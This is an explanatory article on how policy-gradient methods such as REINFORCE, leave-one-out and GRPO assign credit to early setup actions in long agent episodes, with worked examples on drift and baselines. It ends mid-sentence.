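# How policy-gradient training credits early setup actions in long agent episodes

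## What it means to credit an early action

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers now apply the method to agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by running commands, calling tools and reading the results. An agent's attempt can take dozens of steps, and often the only score comes at the end. Training then needs a rule for dividing that score among the agent's actions. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

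The rule matters a good deal for what an agent does early. Before working on the task itself, an agent often takes a setup action, which changes what it has or knows. Examples are listing the files, installing a package, writing a plan and looking up a password. Some setup actions are acquisitive, meaning that they gain access, credentials, tools, computing power or information. If an agent opens password files more often after training than before, there are several possible reasons. Opening them may have helped the agent succeed, it may only have tended to happen in attempts that succeeded for other reasons, or the increase may have been luck.

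*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how a chess program that learns only whether it won could divide the credit among the many decisions behind the win. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, the family of training rules on which later policy-gradient methods build. After the attempt ends, the REINFORCE rule for multi-step tasks multiplies every step's adjustment by the same final reward. Williams found this rule especially slow in simulations, which did not surprise him because it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

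### How an episode runs

An episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on typical episodes. The prompt gives instructions, a list of commands and a description of a real software bug. The agent writes some reasoning and a single command, such as one that opens a file. A sandboxed copy of the software project runs the command and returns the output, which completes one turn. The agent then reads the whole history and writes its next command, repeating this until it submits its changes or reaches the turn limit, which was 40 in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. A test suite then runs, and the attempt scores 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails.

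Golubev and colleagues sampled ten such attempts per bug in each round of training. Before any training, their model solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs. Ordinary fine-tuning on its own successful attempts raised that to about 20%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39%. So an agent can learn from a pass-or-fail signal at the end of a long episode, but these scores don't show which of its actions the signal reinforced.

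In each turn, the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole command is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and training can adjust only the token probabilities. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that agent episodes last 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Episodes in one bug-fixing setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

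*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes older training on single answers as a one-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a reward. An agent's command at turn 2, however, can alter files, reveal information and change everything the model reads afterwards, all before the episode is scored.

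### How the score changes probabilities

The policy is the model's rule for assigning probabilities to its possible next actions. A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the average score rises fastest. For an episode with one final score, the REINFORCE formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (R − b) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J(θ) for the average score they produce. ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase as θ changes. E is an average over all the episodes the current policy could generate, and Σₜ sums over the turns within an episode. The state sₜ consists of the text up to turn t and the condition of the files and programs the agent is working on. The action aₜ is what the agent does at that turn, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave that action. R is the final score. The baseline b is an estimate of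 the expected score, and R − b is the advantage.

The gradient ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) points towards making action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and the advantage sets how far to move and which way. The basic method multiplies the gradient by the same advantage at every turn, whether turn 2 or turn 39. The update therefore raises the probability of every action in an episode whose return is higher than expected, and lowers them all if the return is lower than expected.

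A small case shows the sizes involved. Suppose one adjustable number (a logit, in the jargon) controls the probability p that the agent opens a certain file. Williams worked out this case: the gradient term is 1 − p when the agent opens the file and −p when it doesn't. Let p be 0.1, and let the agent pass 55% of the time, so that b is 0.55. Then, before scaling by the learning rate:

- opening the file and passing moves the number by 0.9 × 0.45, or +0.405
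- opening it and failing moves it by 0.9 × (−0.55), or −0.495
- skipping it and passing moves it by −0.045
- skipping it and failing moves it by +0.055

When a rare action occurs, it gets a large update that raises or lowers its probability depending on how the whole attempt turned out.

Subtracting a baseline looks like tampering with the score, but on average it changes nothing, so long as b doesn't depend on the action. The proof takes three lines. In a given state s, the baseline's contribution to the expected gradient, leaving aside the minus sign, is

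Σₐ π(a | s) · b · ∇log π(a | s)

= b · Σₐ ∇π(a | s)

= b · ∇(1) = 0

The first line averages over the actions the policy might take. The second uses the fact that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. The third holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, and the gradient of a constant is zero. In the file example, a tenth of attempts contribute 0.9 and nine tenths contribute −0.1, so the average is zero.

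The baseline b does affect how noisy the gradient estimate is. If b were zero and scores were 0 or 1, failed attempts would contribute nothing to the gradient, and each success would push up the probability of every action in it. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain b. Group-relative and leave-one-out estimators compute it from several attempts at the same prompt, while a critic, a second learned model, predicts it from the state the agent has reached.

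The same argument doesn't cancel R, because the action can influence R. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a course on reinforcement learning, explains that once you condition on something that happened later, the probability that the agent took a particular action is no longer the one the policy gave it. If opening a file helps, more than a tenth of the passing attempts that started from the same state will have opened it. The cancellation fails by exactly this surplus, which is what training learns from.

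### The true effect of an action

The true effect of an action is how much taking it, rather than not taking it, changes the chance of success from the same state under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the chance of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q(s, not a) is the chance if it instead takes one of its other actions in s, sampled in proportion to their probabilities under the policy, and then follows the policy. The true effect is Q(s, a) − Q(s, not a), and an action is incidental if this difference is zero.

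In OpenAI's definition, an action's value is the expected return when the agent takes that action and then follows its current policy for the rest of the episode, so the value includes the action's effect on the agent's own later behaviour. This matters a lot for language models because their earlier output becomes part of their input. Golubev and colleagues, for example, advised their agent in its prompt to write a rough plan in its reasoning, and told it that this reasoning would stay available when it wrote later commands. A plan doesn't fix any code itself, so it can raise the chance of passing the tests only by influencing the tokens that come after it. That effect is as real as the effect of installing a missing package, even though no test depends on the plan.

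An action's true effect therefore depends on the policy as well as the task. A plan is worthless to a model that ignores its plans, but can become valuable later in training if the model learns to follow them. The true effect also compares taking the action now with not taking it *now*, rather than with never taking it. For example, if an agent that skips a file at turn 2 nearly always opens it at turn 9, opening it at turn 2 has a true effect close to zero, even if the file is indispensable.

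Let V(s) be the chance of success from state s before the agent chooses an action. If the baseline used in training equals V(s), then the advantage of action a, averaged over everything that might follow, is Q(s, a) − V(s), which textbooks call the advantage function. Pan and colleagues argue that it can be read as the action's causal effect, relative to what would normally have happened. They contrast it with the raw expected return, which ties an action to all later rewards, whether or not the action affected them. They limit this reading to settings where the state contains everything relevant, so that no hidden factor can influence both the action and the outcome.

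Since V(s) is itself an average over taking the action and not taking it, a line of algebra connects the two quantities:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = (1 − π(a | s)) × (true effect)

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) derives this as a special case of a more general result about agents that see only part of the state. The average advantage always has the same sign as the true effect, but it shrinks as the action becomes common. If an action raises the chance of success by one sixth, its average advantage is 0.15 when the agent takes it 10% of the time and about 0.017 when the agent takes it 90% of the time, although the action helps just as much in both cases. A small advantage late in training is therefore poor evidence that a habit is useless.

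### An agent that opens a file of access keys

Suppose an agent repairs a software bug in 40 turns. In one attempt out of ten, it opens a file of access keys at turn 2. Across all attempts, it passes 55% of the time. This example has three versions, and its numbers are invented.

In the *needed* version, one of the tests the agent uses to check its repair connects to an outside service and won't run without the keys. An agent with the keys can find mistakes it would otherwise miss.

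In the *unused* version, the agent opens the file but never uses the keys, and opening the file is unrelated to the attempt's outcome.

In the *thorough* version the agent never uses the keys either, but its first turn affects the rest of the attempt. In a fifth of attempts it starts by surveying the project carefully. These thorough attempts pass 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The agent opens the key file in 40% of the thorough attempts, along with many other files, but in only 2.5% of the rest. Within each group, opening the file makes no difference to whether the agent passes.

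| Version | Pass rate with the file opened | Pass rate without | True effect of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 70% | 53.3% | +16.7 points |
| Unused | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Thorough | 70% | 53.3% | 0 |

The score here is the test result alone. Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty for long attempts, which is a thirtieth of a point for each turn beyond the tenth in their 40-turn stage. Under that rule, opening a useless file would slightly lower the score if it added a turn to an attempt that ran past ten turns.

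Suppose an auditor finds that the agent opens the key file in 25% of attempts after training, up from 10% before. The explanation depends on the version. In the needed version, training reinforced the action because it helped the agent succeed. In the unused version, the average push on the action is zero, so the rise can only come from chance pushes that happened to add up. In the thorough version, there is good reason for training to favour careful starts. If their share grows from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, the rate of opening the file rises from 10% to 25%, even though training never favoured opening it over the alternatives at turn 2.

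Comparing pass rates between attempts that opened the file and attempts that didn't can't distinguish the version where the file was needed from the version where the agent was just being thorough, because the pass rates are identical in both. Splitting the attempts by how they began would distinguish them, since the agent chose its second command after reading its first. But real transcripts aren't labeled "thorough", and two attempts rarely share the same opening text, so the auditor has to guess what to split by.

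Zhang proves that if the log leaves out something that influenced the action, even the sign of the action's effect can be impossible to recover. In the proof, a hidden coin flip decides whether the agent acts, and every recorded attempt succeeds. Depending on what would have happened had each flip gone the other way, acting could raise the average reward by 0.5 or lower it by 0.5, and the log would be the same. Zhang therefore defines credit by an intervention that restores the state just before the action, continues the episode from there with the action and with an alternative, and compares the average rewards.

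## Working out the credit when every token shares the episode's score

The standard critic-free methods start several attempts at the same task, run each one to the end, and compare the final scores, without restoring an earlier state to test an action. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Averaged over all the attempts the agent could have made, the credit for an irrelevant step is zero. Irrelevant steps do get rewarded in individual attempts, which is a common objection in papers that propose finer methods, and this seems a crude way to learn whether opening a file at turn 2 was useful.

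### The leave-one-out and GRPO formulas

Suppose an agent makes G attempts at one task, and attempt i scores Rᵢ. The leave-one-out estimator (RLOO) uses the mean score of the other attempts as the baseline:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other scores) / (G − 1)

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this baseline to train a model that finds short routes through 20 cities. Because the attempts are independent, the other scores do not depend on what the agent did in attempt i. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses this independence to show in one line that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

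In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) brought the estimator to language models. They treated a whole response as a single action, since the reward comes only at the end. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a multiplier on the response applies equally to every token. They argued that noise is less of a problem than older research suggested, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. But their experiments used summaries and chat replies, which are far shorter than an agent's episode.

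*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also divides by the spread of the group's scores:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all G scores) / (standard deviation of all G scores)

To avoid training a critic, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each maths question and used each answer's normalized score as the advantage for every token in that answer. A critic is typically about as large as the policy model, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score.

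GRPO can safely include the attempt's own score in the mean, even though this seems to break the rule that the baseline mustn't depend on the action. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a change in the learning rate makes up the difference.

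Researchers train agents with both estimators. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) derives the leave-one-out objective for multi-step agents. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the open model Qwen3.6-27B to complete tasks in simulated apps. *BLPO* (November 2026), a method for long agent tasks, still starts from a GRPO advantage that all decisions in an episode share, but adds a comparison between individual steps.

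There is less evidence about how released models were trained. Zhou and colleagues describe GRPO as a core component of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model rather than an agent. The Qwen experiment started from a model that its developer had already trained, so it doesn't show which estimator the developer used.

### A group of eight attempts

Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and passes twice. For a passing attempt, one of the other seven passed, so the leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 1/7, or +0.857. For a failing attempt, two of the other seven passed, so the advantage is 0 − 2/7, or −0.286. GRPO instead subtracts the mean of all eight scores, 0.25, and divides by their standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

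| Estimator | Every token in a passing attempt | Every token in a failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Under leave-one-out, each token in a passing attempt of 100,000 tokens gets +0.857. The tokens that fix the bug get the same credit as those in a mistyped command that the agent had to repeat.

Now suppose the agent decides at its first turn whether to open the file of access keys, so that all eight attempts face the same choice. One of the two passing attempts opens it, and so do three of the six failing ones. The passing attempt pushes the action up by 0.857, and the three failing attempts together push it down by 3 × 0.286, which is also 0.857. The net push is zero. (Attempts that left the file closed affect the action's probability too, but these terms drop out of the total because the eight advantages sum to zero.)

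The net push on a first action is always proportional to the share of passing attempts that took it minus the share of failing attempts that took it. In this group both shares are one half, so the net push is zero. Each token's advantage doesn't depend on what that token contributed, but the update as a whole does depend on how attempts that took the action scored relative to attempts that didn't.

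Zhou and colleagues make the comparison explicit by rewriting the leave-one-out update as an average over pairs of attempts. In each pair, training moves the policy towards the actions of the higher-scoring attempt and away from those of the lower-scoring one, in proportion to the gap in their scores. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, and 12 of these contain one pass and one failure. The other 16 contribute nothing because their scores are equal. If both attempts in a mixed pair opened the file from the same state, their contributions for that action cancel.

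### The expected push on one action

A single group can give a misleading answer, especially when only one or two attempts took the action. To find the expected credit, let q be the probability of action a in state s, and suppose one logit controls it, with gradient terms of 1 − q and −q as before. With any baseline b that doesn't depend on the action, the expected push on the logit is

q(1 − q) · [Q(s, a) − b] − (1 − q)q · [Q(s, not a) − b]

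= q(1 − q) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, not a)]

= q(1 − q) × (true effect)

The baseline appears in both terms, so it cancels whatever its value. The final score includes everything that happened in the episode, but on average only the action's own effect remains.

In the version of the key-file example where the agent needs the keys, q is 0.1 and the true effect is one sixth, so the expected push is 0.09 × 0.167, or 0.015. In the version where the agent never uses them, the true effect is zero, so the expected push is also zero. The updates of +0.405 for a pass and −0.495 for a failure cancel on average, since 0.55 × 0.405 equals 0.45 × 0.495.

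In the thorough version, opening the file is correlated with passing, which makes it a harder test. After a careful start, the agent's pass rate is 0.75, against a baseline of 0.55, so opening the file gets an average advantage of +0.20. Leaving it closed also gets +0.20, because the agent has already made the careful start in either case. The agent opens the file 40% of the time from there, so attempts that open it contribute 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.20, or +0.048, to the expected push on the logit. Attempts that leave it closed contribute −0.6 × 0.4 × 0.20, or −0.048, so the two contributions cancel. They also cancel after careless starts, where the numbers are smaller.

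This result is about the credit for a choice in one state. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so training the agent on the careful start can still change how often it opens the file.

The factor q(1 − q) also scales the expected push toward useful setup actions. It is largest when the agent takes the action half the time and close to zero when the action is very rare or nearly certain. If the agent opened the key file in only 1% of attempts, the same benefit would produce an expected push of about 0.0017, a ninth of the push at 10%. Training can therefore be slow to pick up a valuable action that the agent rarely tries.

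### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's standard deviation includes the attempt's own score, so the cancellation above doesn't automatically carry over. For an incidental action and a pass-or-fail score, it does. The action doesn't change the chance of passing, and the other attempts are independent of it. The group's scores therefore have the same distribution whether or not the agent took the action, and so does any quantity computed from those scores alone. If c is the average GRPO advantage of an attempt that reaches state s, then c is the same for both choices, and the expected push is

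q(1 − q) · c − (1 − q)q · c = 0

The argument also holds under the common practice of discarding groups in which every attempt got the same score. The rule for discarding groups depends only on the scores, so an incidental action's expected credit remains zero. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the groups that remain. For a task that the agent passes 25% of the time, the average baseline in the remaining groups of eight is about 0.278 instead of 0.25. The paper shows that this kind of bias gives correct answers to hard questions too small an advantage and wrong answers to easy questions too mild a penalty. Its title is broader than its theorem, since the baseline is unbiased when all groups count.

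With graded scores, by contrast, GRPO can favor one action over another even when their average scores are equal. Suppose one action always leads to a score of 0.1, while another leads to 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Their average scores are equal, so by definition neither action has any true effect relative to the other. In a group of two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in scores into +1 and −1. If each attempt takes a different action, the second action gets −1 nine times out of ten and +1 once, for an average of −0.8. Leave-one-out gives it an average of zero. The distortion fades as groups grow, but an auditor shouldn't assume that GRPO is neutral towards incidental actions when scores include partial credit or length penalties.

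For actions that do matter, the division mainly changes how much each task counts. *ResT* (2025) shows that dividing by the true standard deviation σ multiplies a task's expected gradient by 1/σ without changing its direction. In practice, GRPO estimates σ from each group, so small groups add some error. With pass-or-fail scores, σ is 0.5 for a task the agent passes half the time and about 0.24 for one it passes once in 16 attempts. GRPO therefore gives more weight to tasks the agent rarely passes or rarely fails.

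The effect is most visible when one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. GRPO gives every token in that attempt √15, or +3.87, while leave-one-out gives +1. If the agent happened to open the key file in that attempt, that action also gets +3.87. The 15 failures get −0.258 each, which adds up to −3.87. When the file is irrelevant, each failing attempt is as likely to have opened it as the successful one, so the average push on that action is still zero, but the accidental push in any one group can be larger than with leave-one-out.

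Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that such large advantages train models to guess. A lucky guess at a multiple-choice question gets the same advantage as a correct derivation, and they call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious". They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 7,500 maths problems, sampling 16 attempts at each. They replaced the GRPO formula with an advantage of +1 for each success and −(successes/failures) for each failure.

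Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 36.6% with the paper's formula and 34.2% with GRPO. The largest gains were on questions with few possible answers, such as a set of SAT maths questions, where accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 65.6% for GRPO. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, the formula did worse than GRPO, with 53.6% against 56.6%. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the average gain shrank to one point. Late in training, GRPO's accuracy varied about three times as much between checkpoints on multiple-choice tests as on open-answer ones.

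These results are weak evidence that the large advantage of a lone success causes the damage. Wang and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it averaged 34.23% in the smaller model, against 34.24% for GRPO. Within any one group, their own formula multiplies the GRPO advantage by a constant, the square root of successes over failures. This changes how much each problem counts, but a guess and a derivation that reach the same answer still get equal credit. The argument about guessing also leaves out the failures. A random guess among four options is wrong three times out of four, and each wrong guess makes guessing less likely.

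In tests with search agents, their method averaged 37.8% on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for StepSearch, the best of the earlier methods. StepSearch also rewards individual steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advantage formula. None of the experiments measured whether an incidental early action became more common.

### Why noise is the main problem for early actions

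A group's mean score estimates the chance of passing from the prompt, which is the state in which the agent takes its first action, so the group mean is the right baseline for that action. Zhou and colleagues prove, under a fairly mild assumption, that with large groups no other baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a less noisy gradient. But by turn 30, the agent may have found the bug or broken the project. Its chance of passing could be 95% or 5%, while the baseline is still 55%.

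Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the shared advantage into three parts that make the change easy to follow:

R − (average score) = [R − Q(s, a)] + [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s) − (average score)]

The first bracket is luck after the action, the second is the action's own advantage, and the third is how good or bad the agent's position already was. The third bracket is zero at the first turn, but by the last turn it usually makes up most of the total because the outcome is mostly settled.

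In the version of the example where the agent needs the keys, we assume that nothing at turn 1 affected its chances. If the agent opens the file and passes, the advantage of +0.45 consists of +0.30 from later luck and +0.15 from opening the file. If it opens the file and fails, the advantage of −0.55 consists of −0.70 from later luck and the same +0.15. So in 30% of the attempts where the agent opens the file, training makes this useful action less likely. The luck has a standard deviation of about 0.46, three times the action's own advantage.

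Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that updates can be incorrect or even reversed, which is true of a single attempt. They also describe the third bracket as a bias when attempts in different states share a baseline. It is an error in the advantage assigned to that turn, but it is the same for every choice the agent could have made there, so it cancels from the expected update. Their own method, which compares continuations from a shared state, beat methods that assign one advantage per episode by 21.5%. Less noise could explain much of that gain, but the method also fixes two other problems, and the 21.5% figure combines all these effects.

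Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about noise in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. They kept the final scores and changed only the baseline, computing a separate one for each token position. This reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value, apart from a small error in finite groups. On maths reasoning and tool-use tasks, their method with four attempts per task matched the performance of groups of 32. They also explain that long episodes are especially noisy because random contributions from more tokens add up, and the same final score multiplies all of them.

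However, a more accurate baseline at turn 30 does little to reduce the noise in the credit for an action at turn 2. The baseline at turn 2 was already about right, and the noise comes from what happens in turns 3 to 40.

### Does uniform credit reward irrelevant steps?

Gandhi and colleagues write that giving every step the same score is wasteful and "can be actively harmful", because successful attempts contain redundant or lucky steps and failed attempts contain mostly correct ones. *R³L* (2026) similarly argues that a failure at the final step suppresses the correct reasoning before it. Both are right about what happens in one sampled attempt. In the group of eight, for example, a useless command in a passing attempt gets +0.857.

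The statement is false as a claim about what training favours on average. A useless command also appears in failing attempts, and the penalties there cancel the rewards from passing ones. A correct step is also penalised when later mistakes ruin the attempt, but its rewards outweigh the penalties if it improves the chance of passing. Some redundant steps even have negative expected credit, because they use up turns the agent needs to finish.

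*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's credit into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens. It treats the other tokens' contributions as noise, which can have far more variance than the token's own contribution. *R³L* also says that penalising correct early steps adds noise to the gradient.

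The experiments in *DRACO* fit this reading. Gandhi and colleagues had another model judge which steps were responsible for an attempt's strengths and failings, then shifted credit to those steps. This raised task completion on the simulated apps from 82.1% to 85.3% when the judge wrote new criteria for each task and its attempts, but only from 81.1% to 81.9% when the criteria were fixed. With fixed criteria, the average over all their benchmarks fell slightly, from 52.7% to 52.0%. Finer credit can clearly help, but reducing noise would produce the same kind of gain. The comparison provides no evidence that uniform credit was making useless steps more common on average.

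Even with a pass-or-fail score, the pushes on an irrelevant action may not average to zero in a real training run. The run uses a limited number of attempts, so random pushes can accumulate. The full GRPO loss also clips large changes in token probabilities and divides each attempt's total by its length, and either operation can shift the average push slightly away from zero.

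## How far an irrelevant action drifts by chance

Even when an action's expected credit is zero, each update uses only one batch, so it shifts the action's probability slightly by chance. These shifts accumulate because each update starts from the probability left by the previous one. Similarly, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin typically give about 16 heads more or fewer than 500.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable scores, compares this drift to genetic drift, in which a gene with no effect on survival becomes common or rare because a finite population happens to pass it on more or less often. The paper separates drift from scoring errors, since a finite group of attempts gives a random update even when the scores are perfect.

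### The size of the random walk

Take again a policy in which one logit θ controls the probability q of the action. Let xᵢ be 1 if attempt i takes the action and 0 if it doesn't, and let Aᵢ be the attempt's advantage. With step size α and N attempts per update, the logit changes by

Δθ = (α / N) · Σᵢ Aᵢ (xᵢ − q)

If the action is incidental, xᵢ is independent of the advantages. Each term then averages zero, and its variance is the mean of Aᵢ² times the mean of (xᵢ − q)², which is q(1 − q). Hence

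variance of Δθ = α² · q(1 − q) · (mean of A²) / N

Attempts in the same group have correlated advantages because they share scores through the baseline, but this correlation doesn't increase the variance, since the terms xᵢ − q are independent and average zero. A poorly chosen baseline does increase the variance, because the formula includes the mean squared advantage. For an agent that passes 55% of the time, a baseline of 0.55 gives a mean squared advantage of about 0.25, while a baseline of zero gives 0.55 and makes the drift about 1.5 times as large.

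GRPO's scaling makes the mean square exactly 1 in every group that contains both passes and failures. If q stays roughly constant, the variances of successive updates add up, and after T updates the logit has a standard deviation of

α · √( q(1 − q) · T / N )

Suppose the agent takes the action 10% of the time, the step size is 1, and training lasts 1,000 updates. The table gives the drift for three batch sizes. About two thirds of runs should end within the range in the third column. The last column gives the true effect that would move the logit by one standard deviation, assuming the agent passes the task half the time.

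| Attempts per update | Standard deviation of the logit | Final probability, within one deviation | True effect of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.37 | 1% to 54% | 1.3 points |
| 64 | 1.19 | 3% to 27% | 0.66 points |
| 512 | 0.42 | 7% to 14% | 0.23 points |

The largest batch is realistic. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) sampled 512 attempts per update (16 at each of 32 prompts), though they trained for only 100 updates.

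In the earlier example, the auditor finds that the agent opens the key file in 25% of attempts, up from 10%, which is a rise of 1.1 logits. If the agent never uses the keys, a run with 16 attempts per update has about a one in three chance of ending at least that high. With 512 attempts per update the chance is about 1 in 230, but an auditor who checks 1,000 independent habits and investigates the ones that grew most should still expect about four such rises from chance alone.

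### How large an effect must be to stand out

A true effect pushes the same way at every update, so its contribution grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. *Small steps no more* (2025), a convergence proof for a simple policy-gradient method, splits the path of each action's parameter into these two sums, which it calls "progress" and "noise". For an incidental action, the progress is zero at every update.

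Let δ be the action's true effect on the pass rate, written as a fraction. For a task the agent passes half the time, GRPO's scaling doubles the expected push, so after T updates the expected shift in the logit is about 2α · q(1 − q) · T · δ. In the example this is 180δ, which equals the noise of 0.42 when δ is 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points. Smaller effects produce an expected shift smaller than the noise, and an action that helps by 0.23 percentage points still becomes rarer in about one run in six.

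Setting the two expressions equal and solving for δ gives

δ = 0.5 / √( q(1 − q) · T · N )

The step size cancels out. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the difference in pass rates with and without the action, over all 512,000 attempts in the run. Lowering the step size therefore shrinks both the drift and the learning, so only more attempts can help tell them apart.

Large effects can be distinguished from chance drift within a few updates. In the version of the key-file example where the agent needs the keys, the expected push is about 0.03 logits per update. The noise per update is 0.013 logits with 512 attempts and 0.075 with 16, so the accumulated push exceeds the accumulated noise after one update with the larger batch and about six with the smaller. An action that raises the pass rate by only one percentage point needs about 54 updates with the larger batch and 1,700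 with the smaller. Drift could therefore plausibly explain a habit that matters little, but it is a poor explanation for the spread of an action that raises the pass rate by many points.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the proportional part of this calculation to forecast a behaviour's gain per batch, multiplying its frequency by its mean advantage and by a learning constant fitted to a single run. The report compares predicted and realized reward gains across 318 training runs. Because the formula has no noise term, it predicts no change for an incidental action.

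### Where the approximation fails

The calculation holds q at 10%, but the noise changes as the action becomes more or less common. The random pushes grow as the action drifts up towards 50%, while at 1% they are about a third as large as at 10%, so an action that becomes rare tends to stay rare. With 512 attempts per update, allowing for this raises the chance that an action drifts from 10% up to 25%. That chance is about 1%, rather than about 0.4%. With 16 attempts, the action can drift so far that the range in the table is only a rough guide.

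The average probability also moves, even though the average logit doesn't. With 16 attempts, a drift of one standard deviation up raises the action's probability to 54%, and one down lowers it to 1%. Their midpoint is 28%. So a rare incidental action becomes somewhat more common on average across many runs, even though its expected credit is zero. With 512 attempts, the average probability rises by only about half a percentage point.

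The step size of 1 is the least realistic number in the example, because it applies directly to the logit. Samyani and Jozdien applied a learning rate of 0.00004 to a large set of network weights, and how far that moves a particular logit depends on the network. The figure of 0.42 logits is therefore not a forecast for a real model. The threshold of 0.23 points is more applicable to real models, but it rests on the assumption that every attempt reaches the state where the agent makes the choice.

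Convergence proofs offer little reassurance about irrelevant actions, because taking or skipping one gives the same mean reward, which leaves no best choice to converge to. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) studies a one-step choice among several actions and assumes that no two have the same mean reward. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves convergence to the best action for any fixed learning rate, but it also excludes ties.

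### What enlarges drift in real training

Many choices come up in only some attempts. If a tenth of attempts reach the state where a choice arises and the loss averages over all 512, the drift shrinks from 0.42 to 0.13 logits. The signal shrinks more, by a factor of ten, so the smallest effect that stands out from the drift rises from 0.23 to 0.74 points. If training instead averages over only the attempts that reached the state, the drift grows to 1.3 logits. Relative to the signal, drift is therefore much smaller for a choice at turn 1 of every task than for one that arises in a single software project.

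A neural network has no separate logit for each action, so training on one action can change the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) gives a formula for this interference. To a first approximation, training on attempt j changes the log-probability of attempt i by the learning rate times attempt j's advantage times the overlap between the two attempts' gradients. Random changes to the probabilities of other actions can therefore also change how likely the agent is to open the key file. Sharing parameters also has a benefit, since visits to similar states across thousands of tasks count as evidence about the same habit. Whether the interference or the benefit is larger probably depends on the habit. When the overlap is with something that helps the agent succeed, the interference has a consistent direction, so it is an example of what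 *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls hitchhiking, rather than drift.

The drift also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a standard choice, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, explain that such rescaling makes the policy change by more consistent amounts. If a parameter receives only noise, increasing the batch from 16 to 512 attempts makes that noise 5.7 times smaller, but Adam scales it back up by about the same factor. The larger batch still makes true effects easier to see, but the parameter drifts about as far as before unless the developer also lowers the learning rate. This is an extreme case, because real weights usually affect several behaviours at once.

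Drift can also matter more late in training, when there is less left to learn. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) reports the ratio of gradient noise to true gradient for simulated control systems. The ratio typically rose as the policy approached its optimum, and in one system a single inaccurate update near the optimum made the policy collapse. The paper used no baseline, so its numbers don't apply to GRPO, but GRPO has a related problem. When an agent's pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, the mean squared advantage under leave-one-out falls from about 0.27 to 0.05 in groups of 16. Under GRPO it falls only from 1 to 0.56, because dividing by the standard deviation resets it to 1 in every group that has both passes and failures. If the developer replaces the groups in which every attempt passed, the mean squared advantage under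 GRPO stays at 1.

### How a penalty holds it back

Besides larger batches, the usual way to limit drift is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the standard method for limiting the damage training does to a model's other abilities. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

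For one logit that started at θ₀, the penalty pulls the logit back at each update by

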